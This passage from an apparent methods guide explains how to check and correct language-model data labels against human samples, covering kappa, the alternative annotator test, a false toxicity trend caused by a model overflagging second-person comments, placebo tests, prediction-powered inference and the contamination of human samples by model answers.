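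Unless raters record an answer before seeing the model's suggestion, a buyer can't tell those who agreed with it from those who deferred to it. A log of edits helps less, because it shows only where raters changed the suggestion. The log is still worth keeping, along with the exact suggestion and the model version that produced it, so that anyone who later doubts the labels can find out which ones a particular model could have influenced.

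First answers are not completely independent either. By the twentieth item, a rater has seen nineteen suggestions and may have adopted the model's interpretation of the question. Some raters may also put little effort into an answer they expect to revise. A buyer therefore needs some randomly chosen raters who never see a suggestion. If the assisted group's answers differ from theirs by more than chance would explain, the suggestions have changed the labels. For fact labels, the buyer can then check a sample against the facts to see whether the change was an improvement. The choice of reference standard can determine the result, as Baltay and colleagues found with knee X-rays.

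A fair comparison of assisted and unassisted raters also requires collecting the same number of answers per question and processing them consistently. In one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, the unassisted group at first had about seven answers per question and the assisted groups about three. A majority of seven is usually more accurate than a majority of three, so the help looked worse than it was. On another dataset, their software discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because people had formatted them differently, but almost none from one of the assisted groups. The researchers corrected both problems, but a buyer who compared only the final percentages would have missed them.

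Labels from people who saw a model's suggestions should never serve as the reference standard for that model, because its score could rise without any change in its answers, as GPT-4's did. Such labels may also inflate the scores of similar models. GPT-4's and Llama's themes matched each other better than either matched the unassisted crowd's (an F1 of 0.62), so labels biased towards one model will probably raise the other's score too.

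None of these measures detects raters who secretly ask a chatbot, because their first answers may already contain its suggestions and some of them may be in the unassisted group. The measures also need to continue for as long as the labelling does. The DeepMind raters benefited from seeing evidence at first but not after they had practised, so a comparison from the first week may not hold for labels delivered months later.

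## Checking and correcting AI labels with a human sample

A buyer who used a model to label items can ask people to label a random sample of them and compare the answers. Suppose raters and a model each decide whether 400 comments are toxic. Both flag 7% of the comments, the model alone flags another 16%, the raters alone flag another 2%, and neither flags the remaining 75%. In total, the model flags 23% of the comments and the raters flag 9%.

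### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The model and the raters gave the same answer for 82% of the comments. That sounds respectable, but a program that never flagged anything would agree with the raters on 91%. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would match if each flagged its usual share of comments but picked them at random. Both would flag 0.23 × 0.09, or 2.07%, of the comments and both would pass 0.77 × 0.91, or 70.07%, which adds up to about 72.1%. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.721) / (1 − 0.721), or about 0.35, compared with 0 for the program that never flags anything.

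Comparing a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another is more useful than applying the same kappa threshold to every task. On a hard task, careful people may reach a kappa of no more than 0.35 with one another, while on an easy task a model that reaches 0.7 may still do much worse than any careful person.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this question into a statistical test:

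1. At least three people label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and, for each item, scores that person's answer and the model's answer against the answers of the remaining people. For categories, the score is the share of them who gave the same answer.
3. The researcher counts how often the model scores at least as well as the person, and how often the person scores at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
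4. A *t*-test checks whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person, with a stricter threshold for significance because there are several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

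Suppose that on 100 items the model scores better than one crowd worker on 22, worse on 18 and the same on 60. The model then does at least as well as the worker on 82% of items, and the worker does at least as well as the model on 78%. Without an allowance, this four-point lead could easily be luck (p = 0.26). With the allowance of 0.1, the model only has to be less than ten points behind, so the same result counts as a win (p = 0.01) before the stricter threshold is applied. A buyer who cares only about accuracy, not cost, should therefore set the allowance to zero, as Calderon and colleagues advise for studies of whether a model outperforms people.

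They tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some form of prompting. A model could pass on one part of a task and fail on another. On photographs of skin lesions, for example, all the models they tested passed when judging colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

Those models date from 2024. *AltRA-Test*, the November 2026 test mentioned earlier, covers newer models and also works when different people labelled different items. It replaces one of three human answers per item with the model's, and the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than about 10%. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Even with recent models, a buyer can't assume that a model that passes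 on one task will pass on another.

One dataset consisted of small photographs with known correct answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt labeled them at least as accurately as the average person, and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works for facts that people usually get right.

A pass means less when the human labelers are careless, because a model can beat them easily. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the labelers agreed with one another. In the simulations for *AltRA-Test*, random answers sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, and the paper recommends the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Neither test can detect mistakes that people and the model share, such as those in the speed-dating study.

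Another problem arises when most items get the same label. In one dataset, experts gave 89% of summaries the top mark for consistency with the original article. Mistral, a small model, passed the test for consistency because it also gave mostly top marks, although its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer labels.

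The test sets the wrong target for response labels. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets a perfect score on categorical labels if it always gives the majority's answer. If every comment in a dataset offends 30% of people, a model that never labels a comment offensive would pass easily, and the buyer would record an offense rate of 0%. One variant of *AltRA-Test* would catch this because it also fails models that raise agreement among the raters too much.

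### Right answers by the wrong route

Pita makes a more basic objection to agreement as a standard. He argues that a model can give the same labels as trained coders by relying on a cue that usually accompanies the concept they were trained to recognise, without testing for the concept itself. High agreement can't show whether the model used the concept or the cue.

One of his examples is an experiment with older, much smaller models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tended to answer yes whenever the two sentences shared most of their words. This was usually right, so the models looked competent. The researchers then wrote pairs for which the shortcut fails, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". On these pairs, the models' accuracy fell below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing and 97% for expert annotators.

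An error that reverses after a small change in the instructions is another sign of a shortcut. Pita compares studies that used GPT-4 to identify moral themes in comments. When each theme had its own yes-or-no question, GPT-4 found only about 15% of the comments that people had coded as concerning authority. When one prompt covered all the themes, GPT-4 applied the "authority" label so often that people agreed with it on at most 19% of the comments it labeled that way. The definition of authority can't have changed between the two prompts, so at least one of them was measuring something else.

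Pita proposes splitting a concept into the parts its theory requires. The model would test each part separately, quote the words that support its answer, and combine the answers by a written rule. The moral theme of care, for instance, requires that a text presents someone as suffering, that the author treats this as morally important and takes a stance on it, and that the point isn't really about fairness, loyalty or authority. "My knee is killing me" meets the first requirement but not the second. If the final label is wrong, the researcher can see which part caused the error.

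This makes errors easier to find but doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model could also use a shortcut to answer each part. How people reach their labels is partly hidden too, since a coder may choose a label by habit and explain it afterwards. If the buyer only needs correct answers about facts, a shortcut that works is harmless while the items stay similar. It becomes harmful when the misleading cue is more common in some of the items the buyer wants to compare.

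### A false trend in toxic comments

Yue and Vance found a clear case of this in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026). Researchers have long studied whether online discussions become more toxic as people reply to one another, mostly with Perspective, an automatic classifier that Google is shutting down at the end of 2026. Many researchers will probably switch to language models, so Yue and Vance tested whether models would give the same answer as people.

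The study used 1.25 million comments from news sites, grouped into threads. Crowd raters had already labelled every comment, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic. By this standard, 7.6% were toxic. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 answered the same question as the raters and flagged 22% as toxic.

Most of the comments that Haiku flagged as toxic and the crowd did not were addressed to somebody. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single crowd rater, judged against the others, flagged 6% and 10% respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

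Replies address people more often than opening comments do. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that opened a thread contained a word addressing someone, compared with 61% of those at least six replies down. As a result, Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels showed it falling by 0.12. In 70 to 100% of random samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments, a researcher using Haiku's labels would have reached a different conclusion from one using the crowd's.

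Yue and Vance tested whether the word itself was responsible by replacing "you" with third-person words throughout a 5% sample. The replacement removed 67% of the difference between Haiku's trend and the crowd's. When they instead compared only comments with the same number of such words, the difference disappeared.

The evidence is against the idea that Haiku detected subtle rudeness that the crowd missed. Among comments that no rater had called toxic or insulting, the share Haiku flagged still rose from 8% to 43% with the number of second-person words. Other raters, who had seen the comment being answered, didn't find that toxicity rose with depth either.

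Three obvious fixes made the false trend larger. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic raised it by 0.26 points per level, extended reasoning raised it by 0.83, and showing Haiku the previous comment raised it too. All seven language models tested flagged comments with "you" too often, but this didn't always produce a false trend. Google's Gemma 3 27B showed none when the researchers made it flag as many comments as the crowd did. On Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, Haiku flagged harmless comments with "you" 3 to 8 points more often than those without, a gap mostly too small to distort the trend in this way.

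#### Splitting the error into parts

An exact formula explains why some errors create a trend and others don't. Let *t* be the share of toxic comments that the model flags and *f* the share of non-toxic comments that it flags. Then:

model's trend − people's trend = (*t* − *f* − 1) × people's trend + *F* + *T*

*F* measures how the model's false alarms change with depth, and *T* measures how its correct flags change. If the model makes errors at the same rates at every depth, *F* and *T* are zero on average. The first part then shrinks the true trend towards zero, but can't reverse it as long as *t* is larger than *f*.

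Haiku flagged about 65% of toxic comments and 19% of non-toxic ones. The first part is therefore (0.65 − 0.19 − 1) × −0.12, which is about 0.06, out of a total difference of 1.05. The increase in false alarms with depth accounts for 90% of the difference.

This can happen even when the model isn't bad. Yue and Vance give an example in which 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6. A model catches 80% of the toxic comments at each depth. It also flags 5% of non-toxic comments at the top of a thread, and that rate rises by one percentage point with each level below. The model's kappa is 0.58, but its labels show toxicity rising by 0.9 percentage points per level when the true rate is constant.

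#### A placebo test

The formula suggests a simple check, which is to calculate the model's trend using only the comments that people labeled non-toxic. Yue and Vance call this a placebo test because there is no toxicity to find in those comments. If false alarms are unrelated to depth, the trend should be flat.

Haiku's trend in this test was a rise of 1.02 points per level, compared with 0.01 for a single human rater. The human comparison matters because borderline comments, which a reasonable person might flag, could be more common deep in a thread.

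The same test works for other comparisons. A researcher who wants to know whether men or women receive more abuse could take the messages that people judged harmless and check whether the model flags a larger share of those sent to women than of those sent to men.

#### Why a high kappa is not enough

Kappa depends only on how many comments were flagged by both the model and people, by the model alone, by people alone, or by neither. It doesn't depend on where those comments are in the threads. If all of the model's false alarms were moved to the deepest comments, kappa would stay the same, but the share of comments the model flags would rise steeply with depth.

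From this, Yue and Vance prove how much the measured trend can vary at a given kappa. In their data, a model with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many comments as the crowd could produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. With a kappa of 0.5, the range is from a fall of 3.02 to a rise of 7.12.

These are the extreme possibilities. In practice, on six of the study's seven sets of comments, models with a higher kappa usually distorted the trend less. But kappa was a poor guide for choosing between good candidates. When all seven language models flagged about as many comments as the crowd, the two that agreed best with the crowd, both versions of Claude, distorted the trend most. Adding eight labelled examples to Haiku's prompt raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but made the false trend steeper.

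### Correcting the labels

The buyer can use a human sample to correct the model's results as well as to test the model. Suppose the 400 comments, of which people flagged 9% and the model 23%, are a random sample from a large collection. The model has also labelled 10,000 other comments from the collection and flagged 22% of them. The buyer wants to know what share of the whole collection people would flag.

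The people's labels alone give 9%, with a 95% margin of error of 2.8 points. The model's labels alone give 22% with a margin of only 0.8, which is precise but wrong. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, combines the two. It starts with the model's rate on the large set and subtracts the error that the small set revealed:

22% + (9% − 23%) = 8%

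The margin of error is 4.0 points, which is wider than the margin from the human labels alone. The model and the people disagree on 18% of the comments, so the estimate of the model's error is very uncertain.

A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the model only as much weight as it has earned. It starts from the people's rate and adjusts for any sign that the 400 comments were unusual:

people's rate on the 400 + *w* × (model's rate on the 10,000 − model's rate on the 400)

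A weight *w* of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model's labels. Here the margin of error is smallest, at 2.6 points, when *w* is about 0.27. With that weight, the estimate falls from 9% to 8.7%, because the model flagged a slightly larger share of the 400 comments than of the 10,000, which suggests that the sample was slightly more toxic than the collection.

That gain is small, about the same as having people label 75 more comments. If the model had flagged 9% of both sets, and the model and the people had still both flagged 7%, the gain would have been the same as labeling nearly 500 more. A better model saves the buyer more work, but the correction works even with a poor one. It would also work for a model's estimates of how a group would respond, whose bias a buyer can't detect from the estimates themselves.

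Researchers often want to study a trend or a difference between groups instead of a single rate. Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives every item a corrected label that the researcher can use in such an analysis. For most items, this is just the model's prediction. For an item in the human sample, it is:

prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

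If people label a random 4% of comments, each human correction counts 25 times, because it stands for itself and 24 similar comments that nobody checked. A comment that the model flags (1) and a person doesn't (0) gets a corrected label of 1 − 1/0.04, or −24. A label of −24 makes no sense for a single comment, but the averages and trends come out right if the researcher knows each comment's chance of being selected.

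Measuring the model's overall error rates and adjusting for them can correct a trend that evenly spread errors have shrunk, but it can also magnify a false trend. In the toxicity study, this adjustment meant dividing Haiku's trend by *t* − *f*, about 0.46, which increased the false trend from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

#### Choosing which items people label

A random sample wastes human effort when some items matter much more than others. For a trend with depth, comments at an average depth hardly affect the result, while very deep ones affect it a lot. Yue and Vance therefore developed a method called Threadsafe that chooses comments in stages:

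1. The model and some cheap classifiers score every comment.
2. People label a small pilot sample, a tenth of the total.
3. A statistical model learns to predict the people's labels from the scores and each comment's place in its thread.
4. People label more comments in four rounds. A comment has a higher chance of selection if it could affect the trend more and if its label is harder to predict, and the predictions improve after each round.
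5. The final estimate uses the predictions for all comments and corrects them with the people's labels, each divided by its chance of selection.

Every comment has some chance of being selected for human labeling, so the estimate of the trend is right on average even if the model's scores are useless or deliberately misleading. A bad model only widens the margin of error. With 1,000 human labels, the typical margin for the trend with depth was 0.54 points per level, narrow enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93. With 250 labels, it was 1.34, which was too wide. Even with 8,000 labels, the margin of 0.16 was too wide to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no trend.

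The researchers also simulated many such studies on data where they knew the right answer. With 250 labels, Threadsafe's 95% intervals for trends contained the right answer about 95% of the time. Intervals from PPI++ with an ordinary random sample contained it 89% of the time on average and 55% in the worst case. The worst cases were mostly estimates of the link between toxicity and thread length, which depends heavily on comments in short threads that a small random sample tends to miss. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, Threadsafe's intervals were typically three quarters as wide as those from design-based supervised learning. Yue and Vance developed and tested the method on the same collections of comments, so it might perform somewhat worse on others.

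### When the human sample contains model answers

All of these corrections move the result towards the labels in the human sample. If raters pasted some of those labels from a model, the corrections move the result towards the model's labels.

Suppose a quarter of the answers for the 400 comments came from the model the buyer is checking. The sample's rate would then be 0.75 × 9% + 0.25 × 23%, or 12.5%.

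| | Everyone answers honestly | A quarter of the answers come from the model |
|---|---|---|
| "Human" labels alone | 9% ± 2.8 | 12.5% ± 3.2 |
| Plain correction | 8% ± 4.0 | 11.5% ± 3.5 |
| Weighted correction | 8.7% ± 2.6 | 12.1% ± 2.7 |
| Kappa between the model and the "people" | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The buyer would see a narrow margin of error that excludes the true 9%, and the model would seem to agree with people much more than it does. The agreement score rises for the same reason GPT-4's did when the researchers compared it with people who had seen its suggestions, but here the buyer doesn't know about the model's influence.

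In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) analyse labelling error on the assumption that the human reference labels do not depend on which model or prompt the researcher is evaluating. That assumption fails when people take their answers from one of the models being evaluated, and the comparison can then favour the wrong model. Suppose model A is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, model B on 90%, and people on 90%, with unrelated errors. Measured against people who answer for themselves, A scores 74% and B scores 82%. If a quarter of the reference answers come from A, A scores 80.5% and B scores 80%.

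For labels that record facts, the buyer can detect the problem by checking a sample independently, for example by running the programs, and can base the correction on those results instead of the raters' answers.

For response labels, the buyer needs people who verifiably answered for themselves, for example in a supervised room or a live interview. A small verified group isn't much use for auditing the others. With 100 verified ratings, the buyer would probably not detect the contamination in this example, because the gap between 9% and 12.5% is about as large as the standard error of the comparison. It is better to use only verified people in the correction sample. They cost more, but a correction needs hundreds of ratings, not the tens of thousands that the model supplies.

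Labels collected before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are another source of honest answers. The crowd labels in the toxicity study came from a dataset published in 2019, so the raters couldn't have pasted answers from ChatGPT. Such labels are useful for finding a model's habits, such as how the word "you" affects its labels, but they can't show how people react to new slang or whether norms have changed.

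### When honest people get the facts wrong

Even honest raters make mistakes about facts and written definitions, and correcting AI labels against theirs treats those mistakes as truth. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) studies this problem with 10,489 television advertisements and 14,164 human annotations. Researchers may want to know whether "narrative" advertisements sell more, but the annotators often disagreed about which advertisements were narrative.

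Random errors in a score make its effect look smaller. The paper shows that the effect estimated from human labels is the true effect multiplied by the labels' reliability. Suppose a one-point increase in an advertisement's narrative score truly raises sales by 10%, and the human scores have a reliability of 0.6. The estimate from the human scores is then 6%, and using those scores to correct the model's estimate moves it towards 6% too. A larger human sample makes the estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. The model's uncorrected labels sometimes gave better estimates than the human labels, particularly for features on which people disagreed most, but the usual checks rarely show when this has happened.

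A second rater who works independently can solve the problem. In the simplest case, the researcher measures how strongly the second rater's scores predict sales (6%) and the first rater's scores (0.6). Random errors in the second rater's scores weaken both relationships by the same proportion, so dividing 6% by 0.6 gives the true 10%.

The method depends on the two raters making unrelated errors. If both paste labels from the same model, the reliability will look close to 1 and the researcher will see nothing to correct. The method also works only for labels with a correct answer, because it treats every difference between raters as error.

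Better raters produce more consistent labels. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on management research tasks, experts agreed with one another more than crowd workers did, by 0.1 to 0.4. Rewriting the guidelines over several rounds raised agreement between models and people by 0.1 to 0.5 on six tasks, so vague instructions may cause some of what looks like model error.

### What to test and report

Anyone who publishes or sells a dataset with model labels should be able to answer these questions:

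1. What is the target of each label, and what, apart from the raters, could show that a label is wrong?
2. How did the researchers choose the items that people labelled, and what chance of selection did each item have?
3. Who were the people, how well did they agree with one another, and how do the researchers know that they answered without a model?
4. On how many items did the model and the people each give every label? Kappa alone hides this.
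5. Did the model pass the alternative annotator test, with what allowance, and did it pass within each group whose views matter?
6. Do the model's errors vary with any feature that the conclusions depend on? A placebo test among the items that people labelled negative is a good start.
7. What are the results from the people's labels alone, from the model's labels alone and after correction, each with its margin of error?
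8. Which version of the model produced the labels, and with exactly which instructions? A change to either calls for a new human sample.
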